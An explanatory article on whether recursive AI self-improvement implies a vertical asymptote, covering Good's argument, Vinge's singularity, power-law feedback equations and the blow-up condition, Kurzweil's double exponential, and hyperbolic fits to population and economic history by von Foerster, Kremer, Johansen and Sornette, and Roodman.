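# Whether the path to superintelligence leads to a vertical asymptote: intelligence explosions, hyperbolic growth and their limits

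## The intelligence explosion argument and what a vertical asymptote means

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems help to build better AI systems. The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1959 and gave it its best-known form in 1965. Later writers expressed the idea in equations, and in some of these the quantity representing AI capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, without touching it. A process can be very fast without having a vertical asymptote, and this distinction is central to much of the disagreement about where AI is heading.

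### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" from that point on. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began his argument by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.

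1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than any person is.
3. People designed the first such machine, so it lay within the reach of human designers. A better designer can go beyond that reach and produce a machine superior to itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats.

Good stated the first two steps and skipped to his conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the third step in *The Singularity* (2010), where he concluded that every generation will be more intelligent than the one before, so long as each machine uses its full ability as a designer.

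These steps show only that each machine is more capable than the last, which is less than the word "explosion" suggests. The machines' capability scores could be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine would then beat its designer, but none would ever reach 2. Or each machine could be twice as capable as the last but take thirty years to build. Capability would then grow without limit, but nobody alive at the start would see more than a few doublings. Both cases fit Good's reasoning, because predicting a speed or a limit requires further assumptions about how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

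The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added a timetable in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen within four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of Good's argument, because machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, and vice versa.

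Most researchers now call the underlying loop recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly. He includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it, systems that modify themselves and systems that build entirely new successors, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three routes for the feedback: AI can improve software, chip technology, or chip production.

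Recursive self-improvement is already happening by Ord's broad definition. Dean Ball writes in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that the field has long used AI to improve AI. He also reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This speedup is striking, but a single doubling of the pace could fit almost any growth curve.

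An intelligence explosion, as researchers commonly use the phrase, need not involve a vertical asymptote. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. That would be an enormous change, but it doesn't require the rate of progress to become infinite.

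### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let A stand for the capability of the best AI system on some numerical scale. A common way to model feedback is to make the speed at which A grows depend on how large A already is:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate of growth, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the feedback exponent. When p is 0, the rate doesn't depend on A, so A grows by the same amount every year and growth is linear. When p is 1, the rate is proportional to A, as with money at compound interest, and growth is exponential. When p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth, and growth is hyperbolic.

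The table follows one curve of each kind. All three start at 1 and begin by growing at 0.1 a year.

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no value |

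The three curves differ in how long they take to double. The linear curve takes ten years to go from 1 to 2 and then twenty to go from 2 to 4. The exponential curve always doubles in about seven years. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second time and one and a quarter the third, and the full series of shrinking intervals adds up to exactly ten years, much as Solomonoff's adds up to four.

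A curve has a vertical asymptote at a date t* if it passes every finite level before t*. The exponential curve grows without limit but has no vertical asymptote, because there is no date by which it has passed every level. It reaches a trillion after about 276 years and a trillion trillion after about 553. The hyperbolic curve passes both levels before year ten. If the growth rate is kA^p, every exponent p above 1 produces an asymptote. Feedback laws of other forms need a more general test, the blow-up condition.

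Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, without having an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate reaches 1,000% in the hundredth month and 10,000% in the thousandth, but the total is still finite at every date. Rising growth rates are thus weak evidence of an asymptote, although they would imply one if growth were known to belong to the family kA^p.

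Growth can also be alarming without being super-exponential. Ord imagines that AI assistance makes research run ten times faster and changes nothing else. The growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress.

### The two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a curve that rises to infinity at t* has a singularity there. Writers also use "singularity" in a different sense when discussing the future, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

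The futurist sense of "singularity" comes mostly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce intelligence greater than human, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which makes it hard to foresee what follows. He thought science-fiction writers had already begun to notice this problem when they could not extend their careful extrapolations past a certain point. Vinge traced the word to a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological change approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

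None of this requires an asymptote. Vinge described the change as "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. He may have used "exponential" loosely, since he also expected each new generation of minds to take less time to arrive than the last. But even a single machine somewhat cleverer than any person might make our forecasts fail, even if its abilities never grew again. An asymptote also doesn't make growth unpredictable, since anyone who knows a hyperbola's formula can compute its height at any moment before t*.

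In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were combining three separate theories under one name: Vinge's "event horizon", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "accelerating change" and Good's intelligence explosion. He thought their moderate forms support each other but their strong forms conflict. Kurzweil's smooth curves are supposed to let us date future inventions fairly precisely, which cannot be right if the arrival of superhuman minds makes the future absolutely unpredictable.

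Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One was "infinite progress" in finite time, which he said few people, if any, find plausible. He named as a possible exception the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. Sandberg worried that the shared word had led critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

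### What modellers claim for the curve

Almost nobody expects infinite capability, yet some people work with equations that produce it. Sandberg quotes growth economists who reject any equation for the growth of knowledge that implies infinite knowledge in finite time, because they follow Robert Solow in considering that impossible.

Sandberg replies that a simple model of a complicated process does not have to hold forever. An equation with an asymptote may describe the present and near future accurately, then stop applying when some force the modeller left out takes over. This seems right, and the economists' rule would exclude too much. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and biologists still use the exponential even though it predicts more bacteria within days than the Earth could hold.

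Ord makes the same comparison. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite; they typically expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before t*. They claim that a hyperbola fits a substantial part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential. That part may be short in time and still cover a huge range of capability. In the table, the curve climbs from 10 to 1,000 within the final year.

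The same arithmetic shows why the date t* can be informative even though the curve never gets there. If some obstacle stops growth at 1,000, the curve reaches that level about three and a half days before the end of year ten, and if the limit is a million, about five minutes before. Raising the limit a thousandfold moves the date by less than four days, so a modeller who knows almost nothing about the limit can still say roughly when the steep part comes. Sandberg quotes a similar view from physics, that a singularity in a model is an idealisation that points to an abrupt change of regime in the real system.

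If the claim is only that the curve fits for a while, it matters a great deal how long that is, and the early part of the curve gives little help in estimating it. In year two of the table, the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22, a gap of about 2% that could easily be lost in the noise of any real measurement of AI. By the time the two curves are plainly different, the hyperbola is only a few years from its asymptote.

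### Who expects what

Most defenders of the asymptote as a working model study feedback in research itself. Sandberg noted that curves with a vertical asymptote appear in growth models whenever knowledge makes further knowledge sufficiently easier to produce, and he took this as a reason to study super-exponential growth rather than assume it away. More recently, Tom Davidson and colleagues have modelled AI systems that match people at research and use that ability to make AI software more efficient, a loop that can produce hyperbolic growth. According to Ord, Daniel Eth and Davidson, in related work on ever-shorter training times, do not assume that the improvements could actually continue forever.

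If a feedback loop does take off, Ord expects by default a period of super-exponential growth that settles into a very fast exponential and later levels off, and he does not regard this as safe. He doubts that anyone can shorten the time each trip around the loop takes towards zero, which a vertical asymptote would require.

Many people who predict very rapid progress take no position on the shape of the curve. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in March 2025 that Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a gradual ramp-up was more likely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz gave a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027. These are forecasts of when AI will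 reach particular milestones, which could happen under either exponential or hyperbolic growth.

Others expect growth to slow. Sandberg associates the forecaster Theodore Modis, among others, with the view that technology as a whole follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, reaches its greatest speed and then flattens. Sandberg suggests this could happen if the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would leave fewer behind and those that remained would be harder to find. Vinge wrote that if his own prediction failed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work that each new generation of chips required. In September 2026, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* against the belief, now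 widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, that AI will "take off" once it becomes good enough at improving itself.

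## Which feedback laws reach infinity in finite time

A feedback law specifies how fast capability, A, grows at each level. Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use the power law dA/dt = kA^p, which has an exact solution for every value of p.

### Solving the power law

To solve the equation, put everything that involves A on one side and everything that involves time on the other: A^(−p) dA = k dt. Adding up both sides, from the starting level A₀ to the level A at time t, gives

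A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p) = (1−p)kt

for every p except 1. The quantity A^(1−p) therefore changes along a straight line as time passes. What this implies for A itself depends on whether 1−p is positive or negative.

If p is below 1, A^(1−p) rises at a constant rate and A grows roughly as t^(1/(1−p)). A grows with the square of time when p is ½ and with the tenth power when p is 0.9. These curves can become very steep, but they are finite at every date, and every growing exponential eventually overtakes them.

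If p = 1, the formula above reduces to 0 = 0, so we have to solve the equation separately. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

If p is above 1, the power 1−p is negative, so A^(1−p) gets smaller as A gets larger, and it would be zero only if A were infinite. Since it falls along a straight line, it does reach zero, at the date t* = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k). This is the vertical asymptote. The expression becomes simpler if we write g for the initial growth rate, meaning the speed of growth at the start divided by the starting level, which equals kA₀^(p−1). Then

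t* = 1/((p−1)g)

and A = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)).

Suppose capability starts out growing at 50% a year, so g is 0.5. With p = 2, the asymptote is 1/(1 × 0.5) = 2 years away. With p = 1.5 it is 4 years away, with p = 1.1 it is 20, and with p = 1.001 it is 2,000. So if we know only that p is above 1, we know very little about how soon the asymptote would come. The table shows how long A takes to multiply by ten, a thousand and a million.

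| Exponent p | Asymptote | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | 27.6 years |
| 1.1 | 20 years | 4.1 years | 10.0 years | 15.0 years |
| 1.5 | 4 years | 2.7 years | 3.87 years | 3.996 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.998 years | 1.999998 years |

With p = 2, A has grown tenfold when 90% of the time to t* has passed and a thousandfold at 99.9%. In the two-year example, A takes almost 22 months to grow tenfold and about ten more weeks to reach a thousandfold, less than 18 hours before the asymptote. A lower exponent spreads the growth more evenly over the time to t*. With p = 1.1, A reaches a thousand times its starting level at the halfway point, ten years before the asymptote.

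When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When p is 1.5 it takes about 71% as long, and when p is 1.1 about 93%, but infinitely many doublings still take a finite total time.

### The blow-up condition

AI research may not follow a power law. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of capability A, and asks which functions produce an asymptote.

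His method is to add up the time the climb takes. If A is growing at speed f(A), it gains a small amount dA in a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ past every finite level is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

The curve has a vertical asymptote at t* if and only if this integral converges, meaning that its value is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and mathematicians know it as Osgood's criterion. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, which agrees with the solution above.

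The condition also requires f(A) to stay above zero however large A gets. The law f(A) = A²(1 − A/K), with K very large, fails this requirement because it falls to zero at A = K. While A is small compared with K, the curve is almost indistinguishable from a hyperbola, but growth slows as A approaches K and the curve levels off there.

Growth is super-exponential if the relative growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed number. The law f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, meets this requirement but not the blow-up condition. Its relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so the growth has no vertical asymptote.

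The outcome is easier to see by following u = log A. Because du/dt is the relative growth rate of A, the law dA/dt = A log A becomes du/dt = u. So u grows exponentially, and A grows doubly exponentially, as an exponential of an exponential. The slightly stronger law dA/dt = A(log A)² becomes du/dt = u², which is the power law with p = 2. Under this law u reaches infinity at a finite date, and so does A.

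The next table compares four laws. Each curve starts at A = 2.72 (where log A is 1), with constants chosen to give an initial growth rate of 50% a year. The entries show A as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | A | A log A | A² | A(log A)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 8,103 |
| 1.98 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 | about 10^43 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.6 | no value | no value |
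| 4 | 7.4 | 595 | no value | no value |
| 6 | 20 | 194 million | no value | no value |

The columns for A² and A(log A)² have the same asymptote, but the curve for A(log A)² is far higher on the way there. At high levels A² is much the larger function, so a curve that follows it can cover the upper part of the climb in almost no time and still be low shortly before t*. Ord points out that the curve for A(log A)² outgrows every hyperbola but is less "explosive", in the sense that less of the growth falls in the final moment. Under the law dA/dt = e^A, more of the growth falls at the end. When 99.9% of the time before the asymptote has passed, A has risen by only 6.9 units from where it started.

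Other laws besides A log A also give super-exponential growth without an asymptote. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, multiplying again by log(log(log A)) gives quadruple exponential growth, and so on. Raising the last factor in any of these laws to a power even slightly above 1 creates an asymptote. The range of laws between exponential and singular growth is therefore narrow, and it contains no power laws.

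### Kurzweil's objection to the asymptote

Ray Kurzweil, the writer who did most to popularise the futurist singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely and preferred a law inside this zone. Ord reports that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose equations could produce an asymptote, Kurzweil argued that A log A was more plausible than A raised to a power above 1 because it avoided the asymptote. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

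In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to W, our knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computer power. W therefore grows exponentially. He then gives three reasons to think the true curve is a double exponential, which grows faster but still has no vertical asymptote.

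One reason is the finite supply of matter and energy. This is a good argument against infinite knowledge, but it does not favour a double exponential over a hyperbola, because a finite supply would stop both. The A log A curve in the table above passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in less than eleven years.

Kurzweil also appeals to a network effect. Bob Metcalfe proposed that the value of a network with n users grows as n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because doubling the size of the internet makes it more useful to him but not twice as useful. He estimated that the value to each user grows as log n, so the total value grows as n log n. He applied this to knowledge and got the law dW/dt = W + W log W, whose solution is doubly exponential.

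The conclusion here depends entirely on the step from networks to research. If output per researcher rises in proportion to the size of the field, total output is proportional to W² and there is a vertical asymptote. If output per researcher rises with the logarithm of the field's size, there is no asymptote, but if it rises with the square of the logarithm, there is one. Kurzweil offers no measurement that would distinguish these cases for research, and it is hard to see how the value of the internet to its users could do so.

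Kurzweil's remaining reason is the historical record. He reports that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of the century and every year by 2005. Shortening doubling times rule out a plain exponential. Under a double exponential, the doubling time falls by a constant factor over equal periods, which would give about 3, 1.7 and 1 years. It would fall by a constant amount under a hyperbola, giving 3, 2 and 1. Taken literally, Kurzweil's figures match the hyperbola, and a straight line through them reaches a doubling time of zero around 2050. But they are round numbers, too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

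*The Singularity Is Near* also gives a second derivation of the double exponential, which assumes that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially and multiply the speed at which knowledge grows. The acceleration here comes from outside the feedback loop, because Kurzweil fixes the growth of resources in advance. If resources instead grew in proportion to knowledge, as they might if better computers attracted more investment, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², and its solution would have a vertical asymptote.

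### The knife-edge argument

Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case of the power law because it requires p to be exactly 1. At p = 0.99, growth eventually falls behind every exponential, with A rising roughly as the hundredth power of time, while p = 1.01 produces a vertical asymptote. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a process as messy as research had a p of exactly 1, so the only serious possibilities seem to be growth slower than exponential and growth with an asymptote. A law such as A log A looks even less likely, because no value of p produces it. It grows faster than the p = 1 law but eventually slower than the law for any p above 1.

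Ord replies that this argument assumes a power law. If we assume dA/dt = kA^p and pick p at random, the chance of growth between exponential and singular is zero, but only because we excluded every law that produces it. Someone unsure about the form of the law, he argues, should give some probability to A log A. He suggests this law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they benefit slightly from each other's results. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. Ord later found that Kurzweil had justified the law in the same way.

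This makes the middle zone possible without making it likely. Ord concedes that the zone is narrow and that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of it. The continuous equations here ignore the time each round of improvement takes. Without that delay, he would regard the zone as little more than a footnote.

Over periods that matter to people, it also makes much less difference whether p is exactly 1 or only close to it. If A starts at a growth rate of 50% a year, then after ten years it has multiplied by about 131 with p = 0.99, 148 with p = 1, and 169 with p = 1.01. In the last case, the asymptote is 200 years from the start. Over a decade, all three would pass for exponential growth in any realistic data, even though they belong to different mathematical classes. A process can therefore look exponential for a long time without p being exactly 1.

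### Why local measurements cannot settle the question

One way to look for an asymptote is to measure how much faster capability grows when capability is higher. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. For a power law the elasticity is p at every level of A, so one good measurement would be enough to tell whether there is an asymptote, but for other laws the elasticity changes as A grows.

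The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, and that of A(log A)² is 1 + 2/log A. Both stay above 1 and fall towards it as A grows. The elasticity of A log A at A = 1,000 is 1.145, the same as that of A(log A)² at A = 1,000,000. A researcher who measured 1.145 therefore could not tell from that value, however precise, whether the process has an asymptote.

The blow-up condition is hard to test because it covers the whole climb from A₀ to infinity. As long as f(A) stays above zero, any finite stretch of the climb takes a finite time, so it can affect when an asymptote would occur but can't determine whether there is one. That depends only on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels of A, where there are no data.

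Two hypothetical cases illustrate this, both starting at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 50% a year. In the first, growth is exponential until A reaches 1,000, then follows the power law with p = 2. Every measurement gives an elasticity of 1 for nearly fourteen years, but A reaches its asymptote two years after that. In the second, growth follows the power law with p = 2 until A reaches 1,000, then becomes exponential. Every measurement gives an elasticity of 2 for almost two years, but A never reaches an asymptote and instead keeps doubling every twelve hours.

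Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the law, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know how the elasticity is changing, and how quickly and how far the time per round of improvement can fall. He adds that near the borderline, small differences in the law lead to completely different long-run behaviour, and that measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

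Measured returns can still be a fair guide to the next few doublings, because those depend on f at levels close to the ones already observed. An asymptote is much harder to establish because it depends on all later doublings too.

### An attempt to turn the conditions into tests

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to get around this difficulty in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They give separate conditions for the feedback, the resources it uses, investment and physical limits, and propose statistical tests that companies and regulators could run on real data.

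Their core results compare growth with simpler laws. If capability A, above some level, always grows at least as fast as kA^p with p above 1, it has an asymptote. If it never grows faster than a finite pace multiplied by a function whose blow-up integral diverges, it has none. Both results are standard mathematics, but neither covers growth at the rate A(log A)², which eventually grows more slowly than every power law with p above 1 yet has a convergent blow-up integral. Applying the blow-up condition directly shows that this case has an asymptote, because the integral converges.

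Jafari and colleagues extend the feedback exponent to include resources. They add up the direct effect of capability on further progress, the effect of better algorithms, and the effects of the extra compute, data and energy that money can buy. An asymptote becomes possible if the total stays above 1 and no physical limit intervenes. For investment, they assume that lenders cap borrowing in proportion to a company's capital and that profits show diminishing returns. They derive from this that capital grows at most exponentially. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary firms but less secure for an economy in which AI replaces most labour, because scarce labour is one cause of the diminishing returns.

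It is safe to assume that physical limits on power, cooling, memory and data transfer cap the pace of processing at any given time, but these caps do not exclude an asymptote on their own. In the framework, growth is the pace of processing multiplied by a function of capability, so excluding an asymptote also requires that function to fail the blow-up condition. If a more capable system gets so much more out of each operation that growth on fixed hardware is proportional to A², a fixed power supply only delays the asymptote. The caps rule it out if growth on fixed hardware is at most proportional to A, but people who expect a software-driven explosion dispute that condition.

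Some of the paper's mathematics also needs correcting. When capability starts below the level at which the power law takes hold, the formula gives a negative upper limit on the waiting time, and the paper's assumptions don't ensure that capability ever reaches that level. In one worked case, capital becomes infinite at a finite date, and the paper concludes that capability need not do so if its exponent is at most 1. But the paper assumes that capital speeds up progress by a factor whose integral up to that date is infinite. If capability grows at least in proportion to itself multiplied by that factor, its logarithm, and therefore capability itself, must also become infinite by that date.

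A more basic problem is that the proposed tests estimate the elasticity over a limited window of data and then draw conclusions about the whole curve. An elasticity above 1 in that window cannot distinguish A log A from A(log A)², and only the second reaches infinity in finite time. The estimate also depends on where the capability scale has its zero, which Jafari and colleagues place at a chosen reference date. If a score grows in proportion to itself, its elasticity is 1, but adding 10 points to every score raises the elasticity to 2 at a new score of 20. The score used by Jafari and colleagues measures how close benchmark errors are to an assumed floor, so it has a maximum and could not become infinite under any law.

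The verdict that there will be no asymptote is the less reliable of the two. The framework "certifies" it if a test fails to show an elasticity above 1 and the observed growth stays within limits estimated from the same kind of data. Extending those limits to infinity assumes that the pattern continues at levels nobody has observed. And failing to detect a high elasticity is not evidence of a low one, since a short or noisy series of benchmark results would usually fail to reveal a high one.

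## Hyperbolic growth in population and economic history

Nobody has more than a few years of data on AI systems that help to improve AI, so researchers who want to know whether feedback can produce hyperbolic growth have turned to human history, where estimates cover thousands of years. For most of that time, the world's population and economy grew faster as they got larger, and several researchers have fitted the record with curves that have a vertical asymptote. The best known of these curves reached its asymptote on 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

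### The 1960 population formula

Heinz von Foerster was a cyberneticist, a student of communication and control in machines and living things, who worked at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted them with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The year 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November, and the fit gave this date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

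Von Foerster and colleagues based their formula on a hypothesis that people, because they can communicate, form coalitions until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at keeping itself alive, so its growth rate would rise with its size. For other animals, biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. In the power law dA/dt = kA^p, the fit by von Foerster and colleagues gives a feedback exponent p of about 2.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time left before the asymptote.

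They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne's estimate would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. When run backwards, the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula's value at the middle of each year with the actual population. The years in which the population passed each billion, up to 1999, come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). The 2023 figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and the 2026 figure from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reports United Nations projections.

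| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for three decades and, if anything, was too low. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population fell below it from about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, put the population still above the forecast in 1994. The actual and forecast populations were nearly equal around that time, so a small difference between data sets could explain the disagreement.

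The slowdown appeared in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960 and passes 2.1% around 1980. The real growth rate peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and then fell, so after 1980 the formula implied faster growth than the world has ever recorded. But the population had earlier grown faster than the formula, and the lead it built up hid the slowdown for more than twenty years. By the middle of 2026 the formula implied growth of about 270% a year, while the actual rate was 0.83%.

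Von Foerster and colleagues described what would happen if growth continued as before, so it would be unfair to call their forecast simply a failed prophecy. They used it to argue that the world should cut family size to a little over two children. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute that summarises the United Nations projections, women now have 2.3 children on average, and the population is likely to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

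### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas allow the land to support more people, and the larger population has ideas faster still. This works because ideas, unlike most other resources, can be used by any number of people at once, as when many farmers use the same improved plough design.

A simple version of the model shows where the hyperbola comes from. Let A be the level of technology and P the population, and suppose that output is AP^α. The exponent α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is then AP^(α−1). Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, more children live to adulthood, and the population grows until it falls back to that level. AP^(α−1) therefore stays constant over the long run, so P grows in proportion to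 A^(1/(1−α)). If α is ½, doubling technology quadruples the population.

Now suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that technology's growth rate is therefore proportional to P. The population's growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's, so it is also proportional to P. This gives dP/dt = kP², the power law with p = 2.

Kremer tested the relationship on population estimates covering a million years. David Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that in Kremer's data up to 1960, the growth rate rose with the 1.22 power of population, so p was about 2.2. This is close to the value the model predicts and the one implied by the 1960 formula, but Kremer's study and the 1960 study are not independent because they relied on similar historical data.

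Feedback between population and technology does not by itself produce an asymptote. Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, which has the same feedback. Lee made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. As Roodman points out, this produces double exponentials and therefore no singularity. Kremer used a standard economic production function instead, and his model meets the blow-up condition as a result.

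### Later fits and later dates

Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists, returned to the question with United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998. A simple power law fitted to these figures put the asymptote in 2078. They then added oscillations that get quicker as the date approaches, because they had found similar patterns before stock market crashes and when materials break. This moved the best-fit date to 2056. They repeated the fit after adding or removing a few data points, and seven of the eight versions together gave 2052 ± 10 years. They excluded the eighth, which ended in 1970 and differed significantly.

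This range looks too narrow. The formula with oscillations has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series is short, so a close fit is easy to get. Johansen and Sornette also found that world output and several stock market indices were compatible with asymptotes around the middle of the century. Their curve for the Dow Jones index reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

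They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970 but argued that this did not count against their prediction, because friction or finite size smooths out any real singularity, much as friction stops a spinning coin. They thought the slowdown, which began about 80 years before the predicted date, suggested that humanity was already entering a transition to a new regime. This is possible, but if both acceleration and deceleration are signs of an approaching singularity, it is hard to see what population data could have counted as evidence against one.

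Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to make the exercise more statistically rigorous. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considered it a better guide than population to the capacity for innovation. His preferred series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

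Earlier curve-fitters had treated each departure from the curve as an isolated error. In a feedback process, though, a plague or an early invention changes the growth that follows it. Roodman therefore built a model in which the growth rate of output Y at each moment is roughly

sY^B + δ + a random shock

where s sets the strength of the feedback, B measures how the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and δ allows for depreciation. The shocks feed into later growth, so the model can generate many alternative histories. He estimated B at 0.55, which corresponds to a feedback exponent p of 1.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%.

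In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. It did make the timing vary widely in simulations that started in 10,000 BCE. One exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. But when he started the simulations from the world economy of 2019, the median explosion date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. With other versions of the data, the median fell between 2041 and 2060. The probability that no explosion would ever occur was about 1 in 10^69.

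A probability that small is weak evidence about the world, because it holds only if the model is correct. Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Actual growth rates also give reason to doubt the date. With p = 1.55, an asymptote 28 years after 2019 requires the economy to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year.

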